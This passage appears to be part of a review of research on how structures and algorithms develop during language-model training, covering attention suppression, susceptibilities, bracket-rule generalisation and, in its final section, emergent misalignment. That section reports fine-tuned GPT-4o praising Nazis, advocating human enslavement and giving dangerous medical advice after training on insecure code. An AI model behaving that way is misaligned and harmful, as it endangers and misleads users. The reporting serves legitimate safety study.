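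Promoting syntactic attention made both the structure and the grammatical ability appear earlier. BLiMP accuracy began its sharp rise before the attention score had levelled off, which is further evidence for a threshold. But final accuracy was close to the ordinary model's, and the loss was much worse. Promotion also gives the model information from the parser that is not in the text, so it is a poor guide to what a model would develop from the text alone. On synthetic tasks, where experimenters know exactly which inputs matter, imposing the right attention pattern can help far more. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) reports that a model trained this way converged in under 1,000 steps, while an ordinary one had made almost no progress after 10,000.

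### Suppression for only part of training

Chen and colleagues also suppressed syntactic attention for a limited time and then set *λ* to zero. After 3,000 steps of suppression, the structure appeared sooner than in ordinary training and the jump in the attention score was larger. The loss at step 100,000 was slightly lower than the ordinary model's. This is weak evidence of a benefit, because they had picked the 3,000-step schedule from several by its loss at that same step, which favours lucky results. By step 300,000, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

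Longer suppression delayed and weakened the jump until it no longer occurred. The worst time to lift the penalty was around step 6,000, when the loss of the fully suppressed model suddenly fell. Around then, that model became better at filling gaps in long passages, and only later in progressively shorter ones. Chen and colleagues infer that it was learning a strategy based on distant context, which competes with syntactic attention. On their account, brief suppression gives the model some of the benefits of this strategy, but once the model has fully adopted it, syntactic attention can no longer develop normally.

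In the 3,000-step run, suppression ended long before syntactic attention would normally have appeared, and syntactic attention still formed afterwards. The run therefore doesn't show that grammar can develop without it.

### Causes in development and causes at run time

Ablating a finished model can miss a structure that mattered only earlier in training. Naomi Saphra, who co-wrote the BERT study, makes this point in *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*. She adds that ablation can also mislead in the opposite direction, because a head may have lost its function but become so entangled with the rest of the network that removing it still does damage. The title refers to an African bird whose egg patterns naturalists first assumed were camouflage. Later evidence, including comparisons between continents and observations of birds that had spread to new islands, showed that the patterns help the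 bird recognise eggs laid by a parasitic finch. Saphra wants similarly varied evidence about neural networks, and presents the BERT experiment as an example.

The experiment supports her case for intervening during training, but it doesn't demonstrate either of the two errors. That would require an ablation of the finished model whose result disagreed with that of the training intervention, and Chen and colleagues report no ablation. The earlier evidence from finished models agrees with theirs. In 2019, Voita and colleagues found that removing syntactic heads did more damage than removing others. Suppressing the structure throughout training also doesn't show when the model needed it. The structure was missing both while the model learned grammar and when the experimenters tested it, so its absence at either time could explain the lower score. To distinguish between these explanations, they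 would also have had to let the structure form and suppress it only afterwards.

Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, ran all of these schedules on an image classifier. The structure was its class-selective neurons, which become common in the first few *epochs* (passes through the training data) and then decline in all but the last part of the network. Ranadive and colleagues penalised selectivity everywhere except in that last part, over a training run of 90 epochs:

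| When the structure was suppressed | Grammar in BERT, step 300,000 | Accuracy of the image classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 75% | Normal |
| From the start onwards | 62% | Much lower |
| Only at the start | 76% | Recovers slowly, over 20 epochs or more |
| Only later | No such run | Almost normal |

In the finished classifier, ablating the most selective neurons in these parts of the network did less damage than ablating random ones, so ablating them only after training would not have revealed their earlier role.

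Even early in training, the neurons were not strictly necessary. The network could recover once the penalty ended, and a weak penalty made little difference even when applied from the start. In the Quanta Magazine interview *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, Saphra repeats the finding that these neurons harm performance, but experiments by Ranadive and colleagues suggest that the effect of suppressing them depends on when suppression begins and how strong it is.

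The opposite also seems to occur, where the finished model relies on a structure that played little part in learning the ability. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) tracked subject-verb agreement, as in "The keys to the cabinet are", through the training of Pythia models. The billion-weight model was 99% accurate by step 2,000 of 143,000. At that point, two heads in one layer carried almost all the information about whether the subject was singular or plural. By step 18,000, a head in an earlier layer had become the most important.

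Yao and colleagues used ablation to measure how far agreement depends on a head:

necessity = (*G* − *G* after ablation) ÷ *G*

*G* is the model's preference for the correct verb form, measured as a difference in log-probability. In the finished model, ablating the newer head reduced *G* from 3.48 to 1.15, so its necessity was (3.48 − 1.15) ÷ 3.48 = 67%. The finished model depends heavily on this head, although it had learned agreement before the head became important. The three leading heads also changed between step 2,000 and the end of training in all ten runs of a smaller Pythia model. The neurons that registered the subject's number were more stable, and many of them began to send their information through the new head. Yao and colleagues suggest that the early circuit serves as a scaffold for the later one, but they did not test this by blocking the early circuit during training.

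A component's effect can reverse during training. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, gave Pythia models sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". Early in training, the models preferred the repeated name. In the 160-million-parameter model, scrambling the activations at the second "John" raised the average logit advantage of the correct name from −0.75 to 0.17 at step 2,000. In the finished model, the same intervention lowered it from 3.79 to −0.34. Intervening only on the finished model would have given the wrong sign for the effect at the earlier stage.

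### Do finished models use their syntactic heads?

Timkey and Linzen (2026), in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, tested four heads in GPT-2 small that attend from verbs to their subjects. In a sentence beginning "The flower by the bed is", they forced these heads to attend only to "bed". They then compared the probabilities of a word that suits a flower ("blooming") and one that suits a bed ("made"), using a scale from 0 (the model treats "bed" as the subject) to 1 (it treats "flower" as the subject). The intervention lowered the average score from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still mostly favoured the true subject.

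The same intervention on four random heads had a larger effect in 12% of simulated comparisons, too often to conclude that the syntactic heads are special. On a second measure, based on the probabilities of all possible next words, random heads had the larger effect in only 3.5% of comparisons, which does favour the syntactic heads. The evidence is limited to 48 short sentences of one type and to a model that, unlike BERT, reads only from left to right.

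Timkey and Linzen offer two explanations. Information about the subject may also reach the prediction by other routes, or the heads may have mattered more earlier in training and now be vestigial. They cite the BERT study for the second possibility, but could not test it because GPT-2's intermediate checkpoints are not public. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) describes ablations across the checkpoints of a Pythia model with 14 million weights, for a different ability: using context to tell apart the senses of an ambiguous word. Certain heads began to attend to the disambiguating word as the ability developed, and ablating them continued to impair the ability throughout training, so they had not become vestigial.

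## Tracking a small language model's internal structure through training

The BERT study and most of the others described so far each track one ability through training, starting with a mechanism in mind. The research group Timaeus has tried to track how a whole language model develops, including structures nobody had thought to look for, and then to change that development by changing the training data. Most of this work is on one very small model.

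In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on about 5 billion tokens from the Pile, a public collection of web pages, program code, scientific papers, legal opinions and other text. The model has just over 3 million weights, two layers of eight attention heads each, no MLPs, and a vocabulary of only 5,000 tokens. Training took 50,000 steps and about six hours on one processor, so it was practical to save thousands of checkpoints and repeat the run with other seeds.

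### Stages of development

To divide the run into stages, Hoogland and colleagues estimated the *local learning coefficient*, a measure of how tightly the loss constrains the weights, at checkpoints throughout training. They drew a boundary wherever the curve levelled off, and then looked for what had changed in each stage:

| Stage | Steps | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0–900 | Predicts the next token from the current one (*bigrams*) |
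| 2 | 900–6,500 | Predicts common longer sequences (*multigrams*) and begins to use word order |
| 3 | 6,500–8,500 | Previous-token heads form |
| 4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form and the in-context learning score improves |
| 5 | 17,000–50,000 | No significant change found |

The first four stages appeared with all five seeds tested. The timing depends on the measure, though. During stage 2, the heads that would later form the induction circuit began to pass information to one another before this was visible in their attention patterns or the model's outputs.

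The word "drives" in the title is too strong, because the boundaries in the curve coincide with changes in structure and behaviour, but Hoogland and colleagues leave establishing a causal connection to future work.

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) sorted the model's 16 heads by their attention patterns and by what ablating them damaged. They found two previous-token heads, one head that attends to the current token, and two induction heads. They called the other eleven "multigram heads" because ablating them tended to harm the prediction of multigrams. One of the induction heads contributed more to repeated patterns with punctuation and special characters, which are common in code. This classification can be used to check new methods for finding structure in the model, which ought to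 recover the induction circuit.

### Susceptibility

A prefix-matching score can only find induction heads, and a researcher has to know about them first. *Susceptibility* is an attempt at a more general measure. In physics, the term describes how strongly a material responds to a weak outside influence, such as how much it magnetises in a magnetic field. *Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses it to describe how strongly one component of a model, such as an attention head, responds to a small change in the mix of training data, such as slightly more program code.

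The property they measure for a head is *φ*, the rise in the model's overall loss when the head's weights move away from their trained values and all other weights stay put. They average *φ* over many settings of the weights close to the trained ones, and settings with a low loss count for more. If *h* is the share of new data in the mix, the susceptibility *χ* is the rate at which this average changes as *h* rises from zero:

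*χ* = (1 ÷ *nβ*) × d⟨*φ*⟩/d*h*, at *h* = 0

The angle brackets stand for the average, and *nβ* sets how strongly it favours low loss. Baker and colleagues prove that this derivative equals a covariance, which they can estimate without retraining the model or changing its data. When the change consists of extra weight on a single token in its context, the formula is:

*χ* = −Cov(*φ*, *ℓ* − *L*)

Here *ℓ* is the loss on that token and *L* is the overall loss. To estimate it, a sampling program moves the trained model's weights at random while pulling them towards low loss and their trained values. The program records *φ* and *ℓ* − *L* at each point it samples.

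In an invented case with three stops, *φ* is 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, and *ℓ* − *L* for the token "Quill" is 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. The two quantities rise together, with a covariance of about 0.0013, so the susceptibility is about −0.0013. Changes to the head that harm the model in general harm its prediction of "Quill" even more, as expected if the head helps to predict "Quill". For a token where *ℓ* − *L* instead falls from 0.5 to 0.1, the susceptibility is about +0.0013. Baker and colleagues say that a head *expresses* tokens with negative susceptibility and *suppresses* tokens with positive susceptibility.

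These names are a little stronger than the measurements support. Before interpreting the sign, Baker and colleagues subtract each head's average over all tokens, so "suppression" may only mean that a head does less for this token than for a typical one. They also found no simple relation between susceptibilities and an existing method that uses direct effects on the logits to identify components that promote or suppress tokens. The correlation between susceptibilities and the damage from ablating a head was also very small. They take this as a sign that susceptibility contains new information. It also means that separate evidence is still needed to show that the model's behaviour depends on a structure found through susceptibilities.

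The estimates are uncertain. Baker and colleagues say that sampling quality is their main limitation and that the effect of the sampler's settings is poorly understood.

### Pictures of a model's development

Each token in its context has a list of 16 susceptibilities, one for each head. In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) calculated these lists for 260,000 tokens from 13 kinds of text, at several checkpoints. They then plotted the lists using UMAP, an algorithm that arranges points in fewer dimensions while keeping each one near its closest neighbours as far as possible. Biologists use UMAP to plot cells by the activity of their genes, and the paper's title comes from this analogy.

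In the picture of the finished model, the tokens form a long, thin body, which Wang and colleagues call the "rainbow serpent" because they coloured each token by type. Nearly all attention heads express the tokens at the serpent's tail and suppress those at its head. From belly to back, the colours run from induction patterns (the second word of a repeated pair, like "Quill" in the earlier example) to the ends of words. This layering was absent at step 9,000. By step 17,500, after the induction heads had formed, the body had thickened and the layers were clear.

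Another group of tokens sticks out from the lower back, forming a "spacing fin". These are spaces, line breaks and similar characters that follow other spacing characters, as in indented code. Tokens further out along the fin tend to have more spacing characters before them, sometimes hundreds. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model has developed some way to count these characters, possibly involving many heads, but they don't know how it would work.

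### What the projection may have added

No method can reduce 16 dimensions to two without distortion. UMAP preserves which points are neighbours fairly reliably, but it distorts long distances and makes crowded and sparse regions look about equally dense. The curve of the body and the width of a gap therefore mean little.

*Principal component analysis* provides a check that doesn't use UMAP. It finds the straight line along which the points vary most (the first component), then the line at right angles to it along which they vary most (the second), and so on. In the finished model, the first component accounts for 95.2% of the variance and corresponds to the long axis, so the data are long and thin even without UMAP. This is perhaps less remarkable than it looks, since all 16 numbers for a token involve the loss on that token and could easily rise and fall together.

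The second component accounts for only 2.6% of the variance, but it is the best-supported feature of the picture. Baker and colleagues found that, when they analysed each layer separately, it separated the induction circuit's heads from all the others in all four seeds. The thickening also appears without UMAP. Among induction tokens, the second component's share of the variance rose from 2.3% at step 9,000 to 6.4% at step 17,500. UMAP received no information about token types, so the researchers' colour scheme can't have produced the layers in the UMAP plot.

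The fin is harder to judge. It disappears in a plot of the first three components, where its tokens sit in a dense cluster inside the head. Wang and colleagues infer that what separates these tokens lies somewhere in the fourth and later components, which together explain only about 1.6% of the variance. However, the average susceptibilities of spacing tokens change with the number of spacing characters before them, which can be checked from the numbers alone. The fin also appeared with all four seeds, and Wang and colleagues kept only patterns that persisted across a wide range of UMAP settings. So the model does seem to distinguish these tokens, but UMAP creates much of the impression that they form a large, separate body part. The choice of tokens also contributes, because this model's vocabulary produces many stand-alone spaces.

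Its apparent development warrants more caution. In the main run, the spacing tokens separated from the body and later rejoined it, first at one end and then at the other, but only one of the other three seeds showed a similar separation.

### Working backwards from structure to data

Everything up to this point describes models trained on one distribution of text. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, took the causal step and changed the text. They start from the fact that a susceptibility is a rate of change, so for small changes the response should be proportional to the cause:

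d*μ* = *χ* d*h*

Here d*h* lists the changes in the weight of each token in the training data, d*μ* lists the resulting changes in the average *φ* of each head, and *χ* is now a table of susceptibilities with a row for each head and a column for each token. An experimenter who wants a particular change in structure has to solve the equation in the other direction:

d*h* = *χ*⁺ d*μ*

*χ* has no ordinary inverse, because there are far more tokens than heads and many different changes to the data would have the same effect. The *pseudoinverse* *χ*⁺ gives the smallest of these changes.

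It does so by splitting *χ* into pairs, each of which links one pattern in the data, *v*, to one pattern across the heads, *u*, with a strength *σ*. Shifting the data one unit along *v* moves the structure *σ* units along *u*, so moving the structure one unit requires shifting the data by 1/*σ*. If two structures had strengths of 10 and 0.5, for example, the first would need a shift of 0.1 and the second a shift of 2. The second shift may be too large, because the equation holds only for small changes. The method can't move a structure that isn't linked to any pattern in the data.

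For the induction circuit, the calculation reduces to reweighting tokens by their position along the second principal component. This works because the component already pairs induction patterns in the text with the induction circuit in the heads.

### Re-weighting the induction tokens

Wang and Murfet multiplied the loss by 0, 1, 2 or 4 on tokens with strongly negative values on the second component, which are mostly induction patterns. Tokens with positive values kept a weight of 1, and those in between got an intermediate weight. They trained four models in each condition for about 20,000 steps, past the point where the circuit normally forms.

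| Weight on induction-related tokens | Induction heads | Variance along the second component (one model each) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost none | 0.98% |
| 1 (ordinary training) | Usually one, sometimes two | 2.96% |
| 2 | Formed sooner | 2.88% |
| 4 | Formed sooner, often three | 2.16% |

The heads' prefix-matching scores showed the effect clearly, and because these scores don't depend on susceptibilities, they are independent evidence for it. Previous-token heads responded similarly. The variance along the second component is a poorer guide because, although it fell sharply at weight 0, at weight 4 it was lower than in ordinary training despite the additional heads.

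This is strong evidence for the upstream link. Chen and colleagues' deletions only delayed the induction heads in the Pythia models, whereas here removing nearly all of the training signal almost entirely prevented them, at least for as long as the runs lasted. Wang and Murfet's four conditions don't include a random control, but the one Şahin and colleagues ran suggests that the effect depends on which tokens are left out, not how many.

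The evidence for the patterning equation is weaker. The equation gives a direction in which to change the data, but Wang and Murfet followed only half of it. The second component contrasts induction patterns with word endings, and they did not change the weight of the word endings. They also chose the multipliers 0, 2 and 4 themselves, and none is a small change. Most importantly, Şahin and colleagues also suppressed induction heads, and they selected copyable tokens with a simple rule. Calculating the susceptibilities for Wang and Murfet's experiment took about 500 times as much computation as training the model. To show that the extra computation was justified, Wang and Murfet would have to compare their selection with one made by such a rule.

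The only behavioural measure in these experiments is also a limited one, the loss on ordinary text for one model per condition. It was lowest with ordinary training and highest at weight 0, and the curves mostly separated around when the circuit normally forms. This fits the view that the circuit improves prediction, but a model that gets no training signal from repeated pairs would predict them badly in any case. At weight 4, the loss was higher than in ordinary training even though the model had more and stronger induction heads. Wang and Murfet did not test few-shot learning or ablate the additional heads. Their experiments are also not a blocking test, because they changed the data and let the structure change as a result.

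### Removing one fin and growing another

Wang and Murfet also tried to change the fins. For these experiments they edited the text by hand, guided by the pictures, instead of using the equation.

To stunt the spacing fin, they replaced each run of spaces in the training text with a single space, and each run of spaces that ended in line breaks with a single line break. They then trained a new model and drew its picture using the original text. The tokens from the fin were spread out towards the tail, and their arrangement by number of preceding spaces was much less coherent. The new model's loss was slightly higher than the original model's on the original text, but nearly identical on text without long runs of spacing, so the damage seems to have been confined to such runs.

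Wang and Murfet grew a new fin by replacing each closing curly bracket in the training text, with probability one half, with a run of 1 to 50 closing curly brackets. The resulting picture had a second fin on the head, in which brackets were arranged by how many others came before them. They regard this as the stronger test because destroying a structure is easier than creating one.

However, they drew this picture using the edited text, which has many long runs of brackets, and compared it with a picture of the original model on the original text, which has few. Some of the difference may come from the text. The original model might also show a bracket fin on the edited text, perhaps because it treats all repeated characters similarly. A picture of the original model on the edited text would settle this. The stunted fin doesn't have this problem, since both pictures used the original text.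 Each fin experiment also used only one retrained model.

In both cases the data changed how the model responds to certain tokens, which supports the upstream link. Nobody has identified a mechanism that an experimenter could ablate, so it is still unknown whether the model uses anything like a fin to predict spaces.

### The assumption behind the equations

The theory describes a *Bayesian posterior*, a probability distribution over all possible settings of the weights, in which settings that predict the training data well are more probable. Susceptibilities measure how averages over this distribution shift when the data changes. Ordinary training ends at a single setting, so the equations apply to real models only if training ends in a region of high posterior probability.

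Wang and Murfet acknowledge that this is a hypothesis with some theoretical and experimental support, and they count their own results as further evidence. A second gap is that they measured the susceptibilities in a finished model, where the equation describes a slight shift around its weights, but then used them to train new models from scratch. This worked, which suggests that the relevant patterns in the text stay the same from run to run, even though different heads perform induction in different runs.

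The successful retraining only modestly supports the Bayesian assumption, because someone who had never heard of it would also expect a model to develop the machinery for repeated pairs sooner if it trained on more of them, and not to develop it if it trained on none. Testing the assumption itself would require a case where it predicts an effect of the data that common sense does not.

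## Two algorithms that fit the same bracket data

Common sense says little about which of two algorithms a model will learn when both fit its training data perfectly. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, studied such a case with strings of opening and closing brackets. Small transformers, the type of network that most language models use, read a string and answer true or false. Two rules fit the training data:

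- *Counting*: the answer is true if the string has as many opening brackets as closing ones.
- *Nesting*: the answer is true if, in addition, every closing bracket has an earlier opening bracket to match.

Both rules can be checked with a running total that rises by 1 at each opening bracket and falls by 1 at each closing bracket. Counting requires the total to end at zero. Nesting also requires that it never fall below zero. For `(())` the total goes 1, 2, 1, 0, so both rules give true. For `())(` it goes 1, 0, −1, 0. Counting gives true because the total ends at zero, but nesting gives false because the total falls below zero at the third bracket, which has no open bracket to close.

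| String | Running total | Counting | Nesting | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | 1, 2, 1, 0 | True | True | Yes |
| `(()(` | 1, 2, 1, 2 | False | False | Yes |
| `())(` | 1, 0, −1, 0 | True | False | No |

Li and colleagues excluded from training every string on which the two rules disagree. Of the 16 possible strings of length four, for example, 2 are properly nested and 10 have unequal counts, so they could appear in training. The other 4 have equal counts but wrong nesting, so they were excluded. A model that counts and a model that checks nesting therefore give the same answers on every training string, and measuring loss or accuracy on strings of the training type cannot distinguish them.

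### What 270 models learned

The training set had 200,000 distinct strings of up to 40 brackets, half of them labelled true, and each model saw the whole set five times. Li and colleagues trained 270 models, which differed in depth (one to three layers), heads per layer, initial weights, data order and *weight decay*, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero. All reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings of the same type. Li and colleagues then tested the models on 1,000 of the omitted strings and counted "false" as correct, so a model that only checks nesting would score 100% and one that only counts brackets would score 0%.

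Sixty-six models accepted every omitted string, as counting would. Only three rejected every one, and another 25 rejected at least 90%. Eighteen models accepted a string if it began with an opening bracket, a rule that nobody had built into the task and that scores about 55%. They can't have used this rule on strings of the training type, because it would have accepted about half of the false ones. Li and colleagues suspect that these models picked up the rule early in training and later learned to override it only on familiar strings. All 18 had one layer and no weight decay, and many other one-layer models seemed to go through a similar phase before they settled on counting.

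No one-layer model learned nesting, while two-layer models tended towards it and three-layer models varied widely. In some cases, changing only the initial weights or only the order of the data moved the score by more than 90 percentage points. The same strings can therefore lead models with the same architecture to learn opposite rules.

Li and colleagues describe rule-following as all-or-nothing because the models form clusters. This slightly overstates the pattern, since only 53% of the models settled at a score below 20% or above 80%.

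### Predicting the rule from attention

A model gives its answer at a marker that follows the last bracket. Li and colleagues examined where each head attends from that marker, using only strings of the training type. They looked for heads whose attention separates *violations*, the positions where the running total is below zero, from all other positions. A *hierarchical head* does this on at least 80% of the strings that contain both kinds of position. Nearly all such heads were of two types:

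- A *violation-detecting head* always attends more to violations.
- A *sign-matching head* attends more to violations if the total ends below zero, and more to the other positions if it doesn't.

In `())(`, the third bracket is the only violation. A violation-detecting head would attend to it most, whereas a sign-matching head would attend to it least, because the total ends at zero.

Hierarchical heads were a good sign of nesting. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected most of the omitted strings, but 32% of the models that rejected most of these strings had no hierarchical head.

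Li and colleagues also compared several ways of predicting which held-out models would follow the nesting rule. The figures below give the probability that a randomly chosen nesting model ranks above a randomly chosen model of another kind, so guessing scores 0.5:

| Basis for the prediction | Random held-out models | Held-out combination of depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
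| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When results already exist for models with the same settings, the settings are a better guide than the heads. The heads become useful when the settings are new, but general statistics, such as the size of the largest attention weight, did slightly better without any notion of nesting. The experiment is therefore better evidence that attention contains information about the rule than that hierarchical heads are the right way to describe it.

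### Heads that predict nesting but work against it

To test whether the models rely on these patterns, Li and colleagues forced every head in a trained model to attend equally to all earlier tokens. This lowered accuracy on the omitted strings in models with violation-detecting heads, as expected if those heads help check nesting, but raised it in models with sign-matching heads. Sign-matching heads were therefore associated with nesting even though their attention patterns interfered with it. Ablating heads one at a time and replacing each attention pattern with its average both had weaker effects in the same directions.

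This is the clearest case so far of a marker that is not a mediator, at least not in the expected direction, but it depends on how the heads are sorted. The reversal appears when Li and colleagues classify heads by their behaviour on the omitted strings. When they classify them by their behaviour on strings of the training type, which is all that a genuine prediction can use, ablation tends to lower accuracy for both types. The two classifications can disagree, since a quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on the training type switched to favouring violations on the omitted strings. Hierarchical heads still predict nesting when classified on the omitted strings, so prediction and causation do differ in that case. But the heads behind the main prediction mostly seem to support the rule they predict.

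In a second experiment without this complication, Li and colleagues analysed 79 larger models that turn statements into questions and differ essentially only in their random seeds. For "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", the correct rule moves the main clause's helping verb to the front ("Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"). A simpler rule moves the first helping verb ("Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"). The training data fits both rules. Some models had an early head that attended to the main clause's helping verb on familiar sentences. The reported precision and recall imply that 45 of the 59 models with such a head mostly followed the correct rule on new sentences, compared with 8 of the 20 without one. Ablating the heads changed average accuracy on new sentences by less than one percentage point and left accuracy on familiar sentences at 100%.

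In the Quanta Magazine interview, Saphra, a co-author of the study, argues that if structure and behaviour correlate across many random starts, with everything else held equal, they are probably linked. But the heads may not cause the correct answers. Learning to nest could produce both, and Li and colleagues suggest that the sign-matching heads may be a by-product of that learning. Alternatively, the heads may malfunction on unfamiliar strings. Li and colleagues doubt that the heads are left over from early training, because they are more common in models trained with weight decay, which tends to remove unused mechanisms.

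The null result for questions doesn't rule out a causal role either, since the models may have backup components. Tests on familiar data can also be misleading. In the bracket models, the same ablation that had large effects on the omitted strings lowered accuracy on ordinary ones by only 0.6% on average. Li and colleagues also intervened only on trained models, so the heads may still have helped the models learn their rules.

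### The local learning coefficient

Attention patterns may reveal which rule a model has learned, but they don't explain why training arrived at that rule. Wang and Murfet propose an explanation based on the local learning coefficient, which Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define by the volume of good weight settings around a solution. Let *V*(*ε*) be the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within *ε* of the minimum. As *ε* shrinks, the volume shrinks according to a power law:

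*V*(*ε*) ≈ *c* × *ε*^*λ*

The exponent *λ* is the local learning coefficient, and *c* is a constant. Some solutions also need a logarithmic factor. Lau and colleagues illustrate the coefficient using two models with two weights each. If the loss is *w*₁² + *w*₂², the weight settings with a loss below *ε* form a disc whose area is proportional to *ε*, so *λ* = 1. If the loss is *w*₁²*w*₂⁴, it is zero whenever either weight is zero, and *λ* = 1/4. Dividing *ε* by 16 divides the area by 16 in the first model but only by 2 in the second.

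The solution with the lower coefficient is simpler in that its weights can be less precise. *λ* is roughly the number of extra bits needed to halve an already small error. This is 1 bit for the first model and a quarter of a bit for the second.

Bayesian learning favours simpler solutions for this reason. After *n* training examples, it multiplies the initial probability of each weight setting by *e*^(−*n* × loss). Settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/*n* become improbable, so the probability of a solution is roughly proportional to the volume *V*(1/*n*), or *n*^(−*λ*). For two solutions A and B with the same loss, this gives:

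odds of A over B ≈ *n*^(*λ*_B − *λ*_A)

If B's coefficient is 0.5 higher, the odds in favour of A are 1,000^0.5, or about 32 to 1, with *n* = 1,000 examples, and about 316 to 1 with 100,000. The formula leaves out the constants, which could change the odds considerably in a particular case.

It also requires the losses to be almost exactly equal. If A's loss is higher, its odds fall by a factor of *e*^(*n* × difference). With 200,000 examples, a loss difference of 0.0001 changes the odds by a factor of *e*²⁰, or about 485 million. A coefficient difference of 0.5 changes them by a factor of about 450. Counting and nesting can both classify every training string correctly, but two trained networks may still differ slightly in the probabilities they assign, and therefore in their loss.

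### Whether ordinary training prefers simpler solutions

Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI Safety* that this theory is exact only for Bayesian learning, so it applies to ordinary training only by assumption, as the patterning equation does. In *Langevin dynamics along the zero set of real-analytic potentials*, Larsson (2026) sees little reason in advance to expect ordinary training to prefer solutions with low coefficients, but cites growing evidence that it does. For example, Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier with larger steps, smaller batches or more momentum (a tendency to keep moving in the same direction). Each change lowered the estimated coefficient and raised accuracy on new images.

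Larsson also offers a partial mathematical explanation. He treats training as descent with random noise of equal strength in every direction, starting from weights that already have zero loss. In the limit of very small steps, his equations suggest that the weights drift among zero-loss settings towards those with lower coefficients. He does not prove that training converges to this behaviour, and real training noise is not equal in every direction. The drift also follows a continuous path of zero-loss settings, so it could turn a counting model into a nesting model, or the reverse, only if such a path connects them.

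### Changing the choice with new strings

The coefficient depends on the data as well as the weights, so changing the training strings should change the odds. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to estimate how extra weight on each of 1,024 training strings would change the coefficients of nesting and counting models. They compared the three models that scored highest on the omitted strings with the three that scored lowest, out of 30 of Li and colleagues' models. Two kinds of string had especially different effects:

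- *Almost nested* strings would be properly nested without their last two closing brackets, as in `(())))`. The calculation predicted that they would raise the coefficient of nesting and so favour counting.
- *Almost equal* strings have two more brackets of one kind than of the other, and their running total is mostly below zero, as in `))()`. The calculation predicted that they would raise the coefficient of counting and so favour nesting.

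Both kinds are false under both rules, so they give no direct hint about which rule to use on the omitted strings. To make the almost nested dataset, Wang and Murfet replaced 36,600 of the 100,000 false training strings with two copies each of 18,300 new ones. For the almost equal dataset, they removed 67,100 false strings and added four copies each of 19,000 new ones. They then trained 100 new models on each dataset and separately measured the coefficients of 15 existing models on it:

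| Training data | Predicted effect on coefficients | Measured effect on coefficients | Mean out-of-distribution accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 0.310 |
| Almost nested strings | Higher for nesting | Higher for nesting, little change for counting | 0.004 |
| Almost equal strings | Higher for counting | Lower for both, especially nesting | 0.497 |

This is strong evidence that data can determine which algorithm a model learns, even when every training example fits both algorithms. On the almost nested data, all 100 models learned to count. The almost equal data produced more nesting models, though individual models varied widely around the average of 0.497. Wang and Murfet did not train a control group with random repeated strings. But the two datasets shifted accuracy in opposite directions, so the repetition alone is unlikely to explain both results.

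The evidence for the proposed mechanism is more mixed. The almost nested strings worked as predicted, but the almost equal strings worked for a different reason. Wang and Murfet had meant them to make counting more complex. Instead, both solutions became simpler, but nesting did so more than counting, so the difference in complexity still shifted in favour of nesting. They suggest that the change to the data may have been too large for the equation to hold.

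This result is compatible with the idea that training favours the solution with the lower coefficient, since in both datasets the models moved towards the rule whose coefficient had fallen relative to the other's. It counts against the claim that the equation can be used to design data that changes the coefficients in a chosen way. For the almost equal strings, the equation predicted the wrong direction for the counting coefficient and missed the large drop in the nesting coefficient, yet the models still shifted towards nesting. Even the support for the general idea is limited, because with two modified datasets, random guessing would get both directions right one time in four.

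A simpler explanation is that both shifts come from which clue is easier to learn, and the coefficients may change too without causing the shifts. A string such as `))()` breaks the nesting rule at every position but misses an equal count by only two brackets. Training on many such strings could favour nesting because the violations are easier to detect than the small difference in counts. In `(())))`, the difference in counts is the same, but the nesting rule fails only at the last two positions, so violations are a weaker clue. Wang and Murfet's method picked out these strings from a random sample without anyone first noticing the clues, which would be useful even if the coefficient were only a marker of what training will select.

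## Persona features and emergent misalignment

The omitted strings in the bracket experiments resembled the training strings, but in 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that training on one subject changed a model's behaviour on many others. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 Python programming requests paired with code that had security flaws and no warning about them. When asked about matters unrelated to code, the model sometimes praised Nazis, argued for enslaving humans or gave dangerous medical advice. The researchers used the term *emergent misalignment* for broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

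To measure emergent misalignment, a second language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excludes gibberish. The rate depends heavily on the questions. It was 20% on eight selected questions but 6% on 48 that Betley and colleagues had registered in advance, according to Nadaf's *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that the original GPT-4o never gave misaligned answers to the open-ended questions, and that fine-tuning on only 500 different examples had little effect. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on the same insecure code also lowered alignment scores in GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen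 models.

### The educational-code control

Betley and colleagues also trained two kinds of control model. One learned from secure code written for the same requests. The other learned from the same insecure code as the original experiment, but in examples where the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither became broadly misaligned, and the second result shows that insecure code alone isn't enough to cause the effect. Betley and colleagues suggested that giving insecure code to someone who didn't ask for it implies a malicious assistant, whereas giving it on request doesn't.

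*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) reports that the control models, which were trained on the educational data, write insecure code about as often as models trained on the original data. The difference in broad behaviour therefore doesn't come from weaker learning of the narrow task.

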